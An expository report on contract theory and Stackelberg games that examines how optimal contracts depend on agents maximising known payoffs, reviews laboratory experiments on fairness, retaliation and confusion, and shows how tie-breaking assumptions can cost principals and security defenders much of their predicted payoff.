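# Designing contracts for agents who may not maximise their own payoff

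## What does a standard contract assume about the agent?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can use payments to influence what another party, the agent, does on its behalf. For example, the principal may be a company and the agent its salesperson, or the principal may be an insurer and the agent a car owner. In both cases the principal cannot see what the agent does. The company sees orders and the insurer sees claims, which depend partly on the agent's actions and partly on luck. If the insurer bears all the losses, the owner may park in a bad neighbourhood, a problem economists call moral hazard. In contract theory, a contract is a rule that the principal commits to in advance and that sets the agent's pay for each observable outcome.

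Contract theory took shape in the 1970s, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their contributions to it. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) present it alongside mechanism design, where the agent hides a fact about itself instead of an action. In an auction, for example, the auctioneer doesn't know what the item is worth to each bidder. In both fields, the designer sets rules and has to predict how the agent will behave under them. The standard prediction is that the agent will maximise a payoff that the designer knows.

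### The hidden-action model

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents the usual model. The agent has n possible actions, and action i costs the agent cᵢ. There are m possible outcomes, and outcome j brings the principal a reward rⱼ. If the agent takes action i, outcome j occurs with probability qᵢⱼ. The principal offers a payment tⱼ for each outcome j, which the agent accepts or refuses. If the agent accepts, it chooses an action, and the principal observes the outcome and pays accordingly.

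Write Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ for the reward that the principal can expect from action i, and Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ for the payment that the agent can expect. Both parties are risk neutral, which means that they care only about averages. Their expected payoffs from action i are then

agent: Tᵢ − cᵢ

principal: Rᵢ − Tᵢ

The two parties' payoffs sum to Rᵢ − cᵢ, the welfare from the action, because the payment cancels. A contract therefore divides this welfare between them and also affects its size by influencing which action the agent chooses.

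The contract must meet three conditions. It must be incentive compatible, meaning that the intended action gives the agent at least as much as any other. It must satisfy participation, or individual rationality, meaning that the agent expects at least zero, which is what it gets by rejecting the contract. It must also respect the agent's limited liability, meaning that it can pay the agent but cannot take money from it (every tⱼ is at least 0). Theorists usually include an action that costs the agent nothing. Since payments are never negative, the agent can always take that action without losing anything, so participation holds automatically.

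To find the best contract, the principal first asks what each action would cost to induce. For action i the answer solves this problem:

minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼ tⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j

The objective and constraints are linear in the payments, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. It has no solution if the agent could produce the same odds over outcomes by mixing other actions at a lower average cost, because then no payments will make it prefer action i. The principal solves one program for each action, subtracts the minimum payment from Rᵢ, and chooses the contract that leaves it the most. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart introduced this method in 1983.

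A principal can sometimes get more effort by lowering a promised payment. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between no, medium and high effort, at a cost of 0, 1 and 2. No effort earns the principal nothing. Medium effort earns 1 or 7 with equal probability, and high effort earns 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. If the contract pays the agent 1 when the principal earns 1, and 3 when the principal earns 7, the agent chooses medium effort and the principal nets 2 on average. Removing the payment of 1 makes the agent indifferent between medium and high effort, because medium effort was more likely to earn that payment. If the agent then chooses high effort, the principal nets 3.5 on average.

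### A worked example

From here on, this report uses a simpler case. Success is worth 10 to the principal, and failure is worth nothing. An agent who works succeeds with probability 0.9 and bears a cost of 1. An agent who shirks succeeds with probability 0.1 and bears no cost.

The principal solves one linear program for each of the agent's two actions. Inducing the agent to shirk requires no payment, and the principal expects 0.1 × 10 = 1. To induce work, let the contract pay t after success and s after failure. The agent prefers working when 0.9t + 0.1s − 1 is at least 0.1t + 0.9s, which simplifies to t − s ≥ 1.25. Any payment after failure would require an equal increase in the payment after success, so the principal sets s = 0 and t = 1.25. It then expects 0.9 × (10 − 1.25) = 7.875, far more than the 1 it would get by paying nothing.

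| Payment on success | Agent's payoff from working | Agent's payoff from shirking | Agent's choice | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | shirk | 1 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | shirk | 0.9 |
| 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | work | 7.875 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | work | 7.2 |

Working creates welfare of 9 − 1 = 8, of which the agent keeps 0.125 because limited liability stops the principal from charging for failure. If the principal could charge, it would in effect sell the project to the agent for 8. The agent would receive 2 after a success and owe 8 after a failure, so it would work, break even on average, and leave the principal the whole 8. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, call this kind of solution simple but unsatisfying, since salespeople do not normally buy the company from its owner. The principal also usually has more money and so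 can better bear the risk. Older models rule out the sale by assuming instead that the agent is risk-averse.

### Contracts as commitments

Because the principal commits to a contract before the agent chooses an action, this is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied a firm that commits to a production quantity before its rival does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who commit to both payments and actions of their own, as an employer does when it sets pay scales and rules. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) covers contracts and other Stackelberg games with a single model, in which the leader picks a point x from a continuous set, the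 follower picks an action a from a finite list, and both payoffs are linear in x.

A best response is an action that maximises the follower's payoff given the leader's commitment. There may be several, and the leader may like some much better than others. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the leader makes its best commitment on the understanding that the follower best-responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, give a formula for the leader's payoff there. With u for that payoff and BR(x) for the set of best responses to x, it reads

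strong Stackelberg value = max over x of [max over a in BR(x) of u(x, a)]

A pessimist about ties would replace the inner maximum by a minimum over the same set. A principal unwilling to predict anything would go further and take the minimum over every action the agent has:

maximin value = max over x of [min over all a of u(x, a)]

This is the most the principal can secure whatever the agent does. *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (Myerson, 1999) recounts how John von Neumann built his 1928 theorem around such guaranteed values. The theorem concerned two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games the follower's best response is also the worst one for the leader, so the two values are equal.

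In the example, the strong Stackelberg value is 7.875 and the maximin value is 1. If the agent shirks whatever the contract, the principal expects 0.1 × (10 − t), so the most it can secure is 1, by offering t = 0. The other 6.875 of the Stackelberg value depends on a prediction about the agent.

### Five assumptions in one

"The agent maximises its payoff" sounds like one assumption. It contains at least five, and each can fail while the others hold.

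A standard contract assumes that the principal knows the agent's payoff. The linear programs take the costs, the probabilities and the full list of actions as given, and Dütting and colleagues count this reliance on perfect knowledge among the drawbacks of optimal contracts. In the example, the payment needed is 1.25 times the cost of working, so an agent whose cost is 2 needs 2.5 and will shirk if the principal offers 1.25. Theorists often assume instead that the principal knows only the odds of facing each type of agent and maximises its own average payoff. *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) does this for a principal that rewards drivers for eco-driving. If costs of 1 and 2 are equally likely, offering 2.5 gets work from both types and yields 6.75. Offering 1.25 yields 7.875 from the agent whose cost is 1 and 0.875 from the other, or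 4.375 on average, so the principal should offer 2.5. The principal still has to know the two costs and the odds. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, surveys research on designers who do not fully know the environment.

Leaving an action out of the model can do as much harm as getting an action's cost wrong. Dütting and colleagues construct a case with six possible outcomes in which the optimal contract pays about 3.93 when the principal earns 5 and nothing when it earns 5.2. A salesperson on those terms could earn more by hiding or cancelling an order, and the contract is optimal only because the model omits that option.

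A standard contract also assumes that the agent finds the exact best action. At a payment of 1.3, the agent gains only 0.04 more from working than from shirking, but the model assumes it will work as surely as if the difference were 4. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, point out that an agent may lack the computing power to find its best response, or may misread the contract. Dütting and colleagues suggest that such "hyper-rationality" is easier to attribute to programmed AI agents than to people. They also describe a looser assumption that favours the principal, in which the agent takes any action the principal recommends, provided it loses no more than a small amount ε by doing so. At a payment of 1.2, working leaves the agent 0.04 worse off than shirking, so it would still work if ε were at least 0.04. But an agent that overlooks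 small losses may also shirk when working is slightly better for it.

The theory also assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. At a payment of 1.25 the agent gets 0.125 whether it works or shirks, and the theory has it work. The usual defence is that a slightly higher payment would break the tie. At 1.26 the agent strictly prefers to work, and the change costs the principal only 0.009. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that if the principal had to pay this extra, no best contract would exist, because any payment above 1.25 could be replaced by a smaller one that is still above 1.25. Assuming favourable tie-breaking avoids this problem and usually doesn't affect the value of the game. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) found that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games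 (those without special coincidences among the payoffs). But the defence relies on the agent being exact, since at 1.26 the agent gains 0.008 by working rather than shirking and has to notice that difference.

The formula Tᵢ − cᵢ also leaves out everything except money and the cost of the action, including any pride in the work or grudge against the principal. An agent that values success in itself at 0.5 would work for 0.75, so the standard contract overpays it by offering 1.25. An agent that takes satisfaction worth 0.5 in the principal's failure needs 1.75, so it shirks at 1.25. A principal that knew of such feelings could add them to the formula, but contract theorists were slow to try. Kőszegi observes in *Behavioral Contract Theory* that they had analysed many complex economic environments while keeping a simplistic account of how individuals choose.

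Finally, a standard contract assumes that the agent considers only its payoff under that contract. Suppose again that the agent's cost may be 1 or 2, and that the principal first offers 1.25, planning to revise the offer after seeing the result. An agent with cost 1 earns 0.125 now whether it works or shirks. The principal would keep the offer at 1.25 after a success, but would take a failure as evidence that the cost is 2 and raise the next offer to 2.5, under which this agent would earn 1.25 instead of 0.125. An agent that cares about the next contract therefore shirks now to make a failure more likely.

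Theorists accept these five assumptions because together they yield one predicted action for each contract, which reduces the search for the best contract to a short series of linear programs. Without them the principal needs some other account of behaviour, and Myerson doubts that economists have one that is both accurate and tractable. He prefers to defend perfect rationality as an aid to diagnosing institutions. If an arrangement fails even when everyone in it is rational and well informed, the fault lies with the arrangement, whereas a failure among confused people might call only for better education. That is a good reason for an economist judging an institution, but it is less useful to a principal that has to pay a particular agent, because the principal loses the same money whether the contract or the agent is at fault. Myerson also makes a testable claim that would help the principal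 more, which is that people come closer to perfect rationality over the long run and at high stakes than they do in laboratory experiments.

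## Do people respond to contracts as payoff maximisers?

Contract theory is hard to test on real firms because it concerns actions and facts that outsiders cannot observe. Economists therefore test it in laboratories, where they pay volunteers to play principal and agent. The experimenter sets every cost and probability, and can therefore work out which action would earn the agent most and compare it with what the agent does. In these experiments, most people choose the action that earns them most when the contract is simple and leaves both sides a decent share. Many also give up money to refuse or punish treatment they consider unfair.

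### Effort under simple contracts

Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, tested the hidden-action model with 754 students at the University of Cologne. Students played once, each with an anonymous partner, and earned an average of 13.44 euros for a session of up to an hour. High effort cost the agent 4 and earned the principal 26 with probability 5/6 and 14 otherwise. Low effort cost nothing and always earned the principal 14. The instructions called high effort "rolling a die" to keep the wording neutral.

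Each pair first bargained over a contract, and a pair that failed to agree got 5 each. In half of the eight treatments, the wage could depend on the principal's revenue. The agent prefers high effort if the wage after a revenue of 26 exceeds the wage after 14 by at least 4 ÷ (5/6) = 4.8, by the same reasoning that gave 1.25 in the running example. In the other half, only the principal saw the revenue, so the wage had to be the same either way. An agent whose effort is hidden then has no reason to choose high effort, and the theory predicts low effort at a flat wage of 7.

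When effort was hidden but pay could depend on revenue, most pairs agreed on contracts that made high effort worth the agent's while. Hiding effort somewhat reduced the share of agents who worked hard if the players could not talk, but made no significant difference if they could. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that talking helped because a principal may otherwise doubt whether the agent has understood its own incentives. When effort was hidden and pay could not depend on revenue, high effort was extremely rare without communication. Messages raised both wages and effort, although low effort remained the most common choice. An agent who promises to work for a flat wage and keeps the promise lowers its own payoff by 4, perhaps to avoid feeling guilty.

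Standard theory correctly predicted the most common effort level in all eight treatments. This is good evidence that the theory describes the typical agent, but a principal who hires one agent risks getting someone who behaves differently.

Earlier experimenters, including Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein (2002), had also studied pay that depends on output. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt review this work in *Contracts, Fairness, and Incentives* (2004) and report that many studies found signs that fairness affects whether agents accept incentive contracts. In their own experiment, principals could choose between a contract that relies on self-interest and contracts that rely on goodwill.

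### Fines, trust and bonuses

Fehr and colleagues ran seven sessions in Munich, each with 20 to 24 students. In each of ten periods, every agent met a different principal. The agent chose an effort level from 1 to 10, and each unit of effort earned the principal 10 tokens. Effort cost the agent nothing at level 1, 4 tokens at level 4 and 20 at level 10. A token was worth 0.2 Deutschmarks, and the most successful player left with about $72.

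The principal could offer an incentive contract with a wage, a required effort level and a fine of up to 13 for shirking. Checking effort cost the principal 10 and succeeded only one time in three, so an agent who shirked expected to lose at most 13/3, or about 4.3. This was enough to enforce effort level 4 but nothing higher. A principal facing a selfish agent should therefore demand level 4, which brought in 40, and pay a wage of 4, earning 40 − 4 − 10 = 26. The principal could instead offer a trust contract, paying a fixed wage and merely asking for effort in return.

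In the two sessions that offered only these options, principals proposed 135 incentive contracts and 60 trust contracts. More than half of the incentive contracts demanded more effort than the fine could enforce. Agents accepted 78 of these and chose the lowest effort in 48, and the principals lost 7.6 tokens on average, compared with 2.4 on trust contracts. When the demand was enforceable, only 12 of 47 agents shirked and the principals earned 8.6 tokens on average. Principals learned from this and raised the share of incentive contracts with enforceable demands from 10% in the first period to 64% in the last.

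Some of the shirking under enforceable contracts may have been carelessness. An agent who shirked at level 4 under the maximum fine saved 4 tokens but faced an expected fine of 4.3, so the mistake cost about a third of a token on average, or a few cents. Some agents were also generous, with 21 of the 58 who accepted trust contracts working harder than they had to. But generosity was weak, since an extra token of wages raised effort by an average of 0.04 units, worth 0.4 tokens to the principal.

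Relying on goodwill worked much better when the principal moved last. Under a bonus contract, the principal promised a bonus for good work but could refuse to pay it. A selfish principal would never pay, and an agent who expected that would not work. Yet most principals chose this contract when it was available, and agents worked harder under it than under the incentive contract. Many principals did not pay the bonus, but enough paid generously to make effort worthwhile. The success of the bonus contract is therefore only weak evidence that agents do not maximise their own payoff, because a selfish agent who expects a fair principal will also work. The principals who paid the bonus were the ones giving money away.

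Principals who added a fine to the promised bonus tended to pay smaller bonuses, and most principals preferred the bonus alone. In an earlier version of the study, *Fairness, Incentives and Contractual Incompleteness* (2001), Fehr, Klein and Schmidt also gave agents two tasks, only one of which a contract could reward. The bonus contract again earned more than one that paid for measurable effort.

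### Refusing a profitable contract

Agents can also depart from the theory before they do any work, by refusing a contract that would pay them. In *Optimal Contracts with Team Production and Hidden Information*, Cabrales and Charness (2008) had a principal offer one of three menus to a team of two agents. Each agent was equally likely to have high or low ability, and only the agent knew which. Each menu contained two contracts, one suited to each ability level. The menu that standard theory recommends paid 0.69 for an effort of 1 and 0.24 for an effort of 0.33. The most generous menu paid 0.94 and 0.36 for the same efforts. If either agent rejected the menu, all three players received a fixed fallback payment.

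Every menu paid both types more than the fallback, so payoff maximisers would never reject one. Principals usually began with the recommended menu, but agents rejected it often enough that principals moved to more generous ones until the rejections stopped. The menu principals settled on depended on the size of the fallback payment, which should have made no difference. Agents who accepted a menu, however, mostly followed its incentives and picked the contract meant for their type.

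In this experiment, an agent who was sure that their teammate would reject the menu lost nothing by rejecting it too. Cabrales and Charness found that agents were more likely to reject a menu if their teammate had rejected one in the previous period. They suggest that agents were learning a social norm, but some may have rejected because they expected another rejection.

### A mechanism that fines lies

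An agent can limit the principal's gain by refusing a contract, but can do far more damage when the rules include large penalties, as they do in some of the best-known mechanisms in economic theory.

These mechanisms address the hold-up problem. A seller can make a good more valuable by working harder, but once the work is done the buyer can insist on a low price. The seller expects this and so doesn't do the extra work. A contract that tied the price to the good's value would solve the problem, but a court cannot tell what the good is worth to the buyer. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 how to get the buyer and seller, who both know the value, to reveal it truthfully. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole later used the idea to question a large body of economics based on the assumption that such contracts are impossible.

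Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, tested a mechanism of this kind. An earlier version of the study, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, sets out the rules:

1. The seller chooses low effort, which costs 30 and makes a good worth 120 to the buyer, or high effort, which costs 120 and makes a good worth 260.
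2. The buyer sees the value v and announces a value a, from 100 to 300 in steps of 20. The announcement sets the price at 70 + 0.75 × (a − 100).
3. The seller either trades at that price or challenges the announcement. A challenge immediately costs the buyer a fine of 250.
4. After a challenge, an arbitrator offers the buyer the good for a + 5. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives this price and the buyer's fine. If the buyer refuses, no trade takes place and the seller also pays a fine of 250.

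The arbitrator's offer exposes a buyer who has understated the good's value, because only that buyer gains by accepting it. Suppose the good is worth 260. A buyer who announced 240 can buy it for 245 and gains 15 by accepting. If the buyer announced 260, the price is 265, which is more than the good is worth, so the buyer refuses. The table gives both parties' payoffs after high effort, with the seller's cost of 120 subtracted.

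| What happens | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces 260, seller trades | 70 | 70 |
| Buyer announces 260, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −250 | −370 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller trades | 85 | 55 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller challenges, buyer accepts | −235 | 375 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −250 | −370 |

Theorists solve the game backwards. A buyer who lied accepts the arbitrator's offer, because −235 is better than −250. The seller therefore challenges a lie, which raises its payoff from 55 to 375, but does not challenge the truth, because that would reduce its payoff from 70 to −370. The buyer foresees this and tells the truth, so nobody pays a fine. The price now reflects the good's value, so the seller chooses high effort, which earns it 70 rather than 55. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is an outcome in which every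 move is best, given that all later moves will be. Designing rules to produce one is called subgame-perfect implementation.

Without the mechanism, the buyer would announce 100 whatever the value and pay 70. The seller would choose low effort, and the pair would earn 50 and 40 instead of 70 each.

### What buyers and sellers did

At the University of Melbourne, 280 students took part in the experiment's main treatment and first follow-ups. Each began with $20 that they could lose, and two lost it all. The main treatment ran for ten periods with changing partners and produced 460 trades.

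Sellers chose high effort in 260 of these trades. Buyers then reported the true value in only 96 of them and usually told a small lie, understating it by 60 or less. Sellers challenged about a quarter of the small lies. When sellers challenged a lie of any size, buyers refused the arbitrator's offer in 64 of 79 cases, even though refusing reduced their own payoff. The average pair earned 7 in total, compared with 140 in theory and 90 without the mechanism. In ten further periods, either party could opt out of the mechanism beforehand, and 65% of pairs went without it.

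Fehr and colleagues attribute the refusals to retaliation. After an announcement of 240, refusing costs the buyer 15 and the seller 745, so a buyer willing to pay slightly more than two cents to take a dollar from the seller will refuse. Buyers refused less often when refusing cost them more. All 29 challenged buyers who had announced 220 or 240 refused, giving up 35 or 15. Of the 15 who had announced less than 200, for whom refusing cost at least 75, 8 refused.

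The possibility of retaliation undermines every earlier step. A seller who sees an announcement of 240 gains from a challenge only if the buyer is at least 57% likely to accept it. Most sellers expected a refusal and let small lies pass, which was the right choice for a payoff maximiser. They challenged fewer small lies as the periods went by. Myerson's expectation that people approach rationality with practice may still hold for the sellers, but their learning took buyers and sellers further from the outcome the mechanism was designed to produce.

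Most buyers correctly thought that sellers were unlikely to challenge a small lie, but challenges were still frequent enough to make lying unprofitable. Sellers challenged 18% of announcements of 240 and 3 of the 96 truthful announcements of 260. At those rates, a buyer who refused after every challenge would earn about 25 on average by announcing 240 and about 60 by telling the truth. Buyers therefore lost money both by lying and by refusing after a challenge.

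### Error, fear, fairness or retaliation?

A buyer might refuse the arbitrator's offer by mistake. Economists often describe mistakes with a quantal response model, in which a person chooses at random but is more likely to choose better options, and so picks the worse of two options less than half the time. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report that buyers refused the offer in 94% of challenges to small lies after high effort, which is far too often for random error of this kind. All eight buyers whom sellers challenged after a truthful announcement correctly refused, so none made the opposite mistake of accepting.

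A systematic misunderstanding could still explain so many refusals. To check, Fehr and colleagues gave 80 further subjects intensive training, in which they explained each party's incentives to the other and had everyone play six rounds against a computer that maximised its own payoff. Sellers then challenged 72% of small lies after high effort, up from 26%. Trained buyers refused 49% of justified challenges after high effort, compared with 83% under ordinary instructions. This suggests that training reduced retaliation, although Fehr and colleagues conclude in the appendix that it did not. Fewer buyers lied after training, so the two groups may not be comparable, but confusion probably explains a good part of the original refusals. It is less likely to explain the rest, because 15 of the 20 trained buyers who had announced 240 still refused.

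Another explanation is what people believe about each other. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a Moore–Repullo mechanism in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016), both with perfect information and with slight uncertainty about the good's value. Many buyers lied even when information was perfect, and a substantial share of the lies came from people with pessimistic beliefs. A buyer who doubts the seller's rationality may fear a challenge even after telling the truth, so lying can still maximise the buyer's expected payoff.

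Fehr and colleagues found clear signs of this fear in two variants of their experiment. In the first, they lowered all the prices by 20 to make telling the truth more attractive. After high effort, 38% of buyers then announced more than the true value, apparently to be safe from a challenge. In the second, they also cut the fine from 250 to 80, hoping to provoke less retaliation. After high effort, 41% of buyers now announced the lowest possible value. Sellers challenged all of these lies, and the buyers almost always accepted the arbitrator's low price, which left them with 75. Telling the truth would have earned them 90, or −80 if the seller challenged it. Buyers who turned down a fair bet in a separate task were much more likely to choose the certain 75.

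Another variant separates buyers' fear of being challenged from their retaliation against challenges. It kept the lower prices and the high fine but barred sellers from challenging truthful announcements. After high effort, buyers stopped announcing more than the true value. They still refused the arbitrator's offer after 87% of challenges to small lies, compared with 79% when sellers could challenge any announcement. Fear therefore explains many false announcements but cannot explain the refusals, because the seller has no moves left once the arbitrator makes an offer.

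Fairness is harder to separate from retaliation. In a simple model of fairness, people dislike unequal payoffs whatever caused them. A buyer who announced 240 and accepts the arbitrator's offer ends up 610 behind the seller, while one who refuses ends up 120 ahead. A buyer who particularly dislikes being behind would therefore refuse even without any wish to punish the seller. To tell the two motives apart, an experimenter could impose the same losses by chance in some trades and by the seller's choice in others.

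The best evidence for retaliation as a motive comes from a questionnaire about how people respond to hostile and kind acts, which the subjects filled in two weeks before the experiment. Buyers who scored above the median for returning harm were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort. People who know that they will retaliate may well expect sellers not to challenge them. After low effort, however, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant, and sellers' scores did not predict whether they challenged.

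### A mechanism that allows for retaliation

Fehr and colleagues used these findings to design a new mechanism. The buyer and seller announce the value at the same time and trade immediately if they agree. If they disagree, the seller pays its fine at once and then decides whether to challenge the buyer.

The change makes the seller more willing to challenge a lie. The seller has already paid the fine, so a refusal no longer adds a fine, and the seller now has its own grievance against the buyer for lying. Under the original rules, a seller who expected a refusal would challenge an announcement of 240 only if it would pay $1.27 to take a dollar from the buyer, which is rare. With the same prices and fines, the new rules lower that figure to about 52 cents. Their drawback, in theory, is that the two parties can sometimes settle on the same false announcement.

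Figures in the appendix make it possible to compare both mechanisms with and without intensive training.

| Mechanism | Training | Sellers choosing high effort | Buyers truthful after high effort | Justified challenges that buyers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 57% | 37% | 64 of 79 |
| Original | intensive | 78% | 66% | 36 of 71 |
| Redesigned | ordinary | 70% | 75% | 13 of 50 |
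| Redesigned | intensive | 92% | 94% | 5 of 20 |

The redesign and the training each improved honesty, and they worked best together. Without intensive training, the new rules produced 131 disputes in 400 trades in which the buyer had not understated the value, compared with 22 disputes with the training. Retaliation and confusion each accounted for a large part of the problem, so a designer would have needed to allow for both.

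Designers could also try to remove the opportunity for retaliation by ensuring that neither party's announcement can change the other's payoff. Fehr and colleagues prove that if the payments must also balance and both parties must want to tell the truth, only fixed-price contracts remain. When both the buyer's value and the seller's cost can vary, the contract cannot depend on either, so the seller has no reason to make the good more valuable to the buyer.

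## Why can a small departure ruin an optimal contract?

In the experiments above, some agents shirked even when working would have earned them slightly more. Under an optimal contract, the principal can lose almost all of their payoff from such a small mistake, because the cheapest way to induce a costly action leaves the agent no worse off if they choose some other action.

### How the cheapest contract creates a tie

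Suppose a contract makes the agent strictly prefer a costly action to every other action. The principal can then cut every payment by the same small percentage without changing which action the agent prefers, so the original contract was not the cheapest. The principal can keep cutting until some other action becomes exactly as attractive as the intended one. Economists then say that an incentive constraint binds.

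In the running example, the agent is indifferent between working and shirking at a payment of 1.25. If the agent shirks, the principal expects 0.1 × (10 − 1.25) = 0.875 instead of 7.875, a loss of 7. The principal would have done better by offering no pay, which yields 1, because an agent who shirks still collects 1.25 with probability 0.1.

The same thing happens with a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. Dütting and colleagues show that the principal's payoff rises linearly as the share falls, then drops suddenly when the agent switches to a less productive action. The best share for inducing an action is therefore the lowest one that still induces it. This share equals the action's extra cost divided by its extra reward, both relative to the action the agent would otherwise switch to. In the running example this is 1 ÷ (9 − 1) = 12.5%, which again comes to 1.25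 out of 10.

A contract with several payments can create several ties. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the set of contracts that satisfy its constraints. With m payments to choose, at least m constraints bind at a corner. Each payment of zero makes one constraint bind, and the rest must be incentive constraints, so there are at least as many ties as payments above zero. The six-outcome contract that Dütting and colleagues use to criticise optimal contracts has three payments above zero, and the agent has four actions. The agent earns about 0.036 from each action, while the principal's payoff ranges from 1.98 to 2.95.

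Some ties are less harmful to the principal. In the earlier example with three levels of effort, the optimal contract gives the agent 0.5 for either medium or high effort. The principal nets 3.5 if the agent chooses high effort and 2.5 if it chooses medium, and both are more than the 2 it would net under the contract it started with. The amount the principal can lose from a tie depends on how much its own payoff differs between the tied actions.

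There are also reasons to expect some agents to break ties in the principal's favour. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) cite evidence that agents make "gifts" of effort to their employers, and add that an agent may follow a recommendation because working out a better action is difficult. But some agents in the Munich experiment erred against the principal's interests by shirking under enforceable contracts.

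In the running example, a payment of 1.25 leaves the agent indifferent between working and not working, so the principal relies on its goodwill. Offering 1.25 beats offering nothing if the agent works at least 2% of the time. The better comparison is with a more generous contract. A payment of 2 makes working better for the agent by 0.6, and if this is enough to ensure that it works, the principal expects 7.2. Offering 1.25 beats that only if the indifferent agent works more than 90% of the time.

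### Ties in Stackelberg games

Other Stackelberg games have the same weakness. In a security game, a defender commits to random patrols, and an attacker observes the patrol probabilities before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service have used systems based on such games. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, explain that the solutions regularly contain ties. A defender with few guards avoids protecting any target more than necessary, which usually leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets.

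Bulinski and colleagues prove that if both players' payoffs in a finite game are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment. If that commitment is to one action, the follower has only one best response. If the leader randomises instead, the follower has at least one other best response that makes the leader worse off.

As long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate as the leader shifts probability from one action to another. A leader that gains from a shift should therefore continue until it is playing a single action or the follower is about to switch responses. The following game, which adds numbers to an example by Bulinski and colleagues, illustrates this. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

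| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader wants the follower to play Right, but the follower wants to play Right only if Down is at least as likely as Up. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. The leader can gain by raising the chance of Up to one half, where the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. Standard theory then predicts a payoff of 2.5 for the leader, but if the follower plays Left, the leader gets only 0.5. Committing to Down has a lower predicted payoff, but the follower would have to give up 1 to play Left.

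### What an agent who errs at random delivers

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, calculate how far the standard prediction is from what the leader gets when the follower makes random errors. They describe these errors with the quantal response model. Let T be the set of best responses to the leader's standard commitment, and let Dₖ be the leader's payoff if the follower chooses response k. They prove that

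predicted payoff = max over k in T of Dₖ

actual payoff → (1/|T|) × Σ over k in T of Dₖ, as the follower becomes more precise

where |T| is the number of tied responses. The leader plans on the best of the ties and gets their average.

Any response outside T pays the follower less than the tied responses in T, so the chance that the follower chooses it falls to zero as the follower becomes more precise. The responses in T all pay the follower the same, so it chooses each equally often, however precise it is. The leader's payoff therefore approaches the average over T, which equals the maximum only if the leader values all the tied responses equally.

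In the running example, the principal would expect 7.875 from a perfect agent but only (7.875 + 0.875) ÷ 2 = 4.375 from an almost perfect one. The whole difference comes from the assumption about how the agent breaks ties. The average applies only if the agent chooses evenly between options that are equally good for it. An agent that always broke ties in the principal's favour would deliver 7.875, and one that always broke them against the principal would deliver 0.875.

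Rahman and colleagues then simulated a defender who hides a decoy in a computer network to trap an attacker. The defender commits to the probability of placing the decoy on each machine, and the attacker sees these probabilities before picking a machine. The networks had 8 and 16 machines with real software vulnerabilities, and the payoffs came from two versions of a standard system for scoring their severity. The results for the larger network were very different under the two versions.

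| Scoring system | Tied targets | Defender's predicted payoff | Payoff against a quantal attacker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | 5 | −76.9 | −77.4 | about 0.5 |
| Version 2 | 9 | −63.1 | about −80 | about 17 |

The defender valued the tied targets almost equally under version 3, where they were three copies of one vulnerable server and two copies of a gateway. Under version 2, the defender's payoffs from the tied targets ranged from −63.1 to −91.7, so an even split among them was much worse than the best case.

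Rahman and colleagues also computed commitments designed for a quantal attacker and compared them with the standard one. They tested six values of the attacker's precision as assumed by the defender against six true values, in four games that combined two networks with two scoring systems. The quantal commitment did better in all 144 comparisons, even when the defender's assumption was badly wrong. In the game with five tied targets, it gained between 0.03 and 0.49 points.

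In a separate test, Rahman and colleagues varied the costs and rewards of the larger network across 25 settings and reported gains of 46% to 175%. These percentages are a poor guide to the size of the benefit, because the zero point of the payoffs is arbitrary and the same comparison in the five-target game gives a gain of only about 0.2%. They call the absolute gains modest and put more weight on their consistency.

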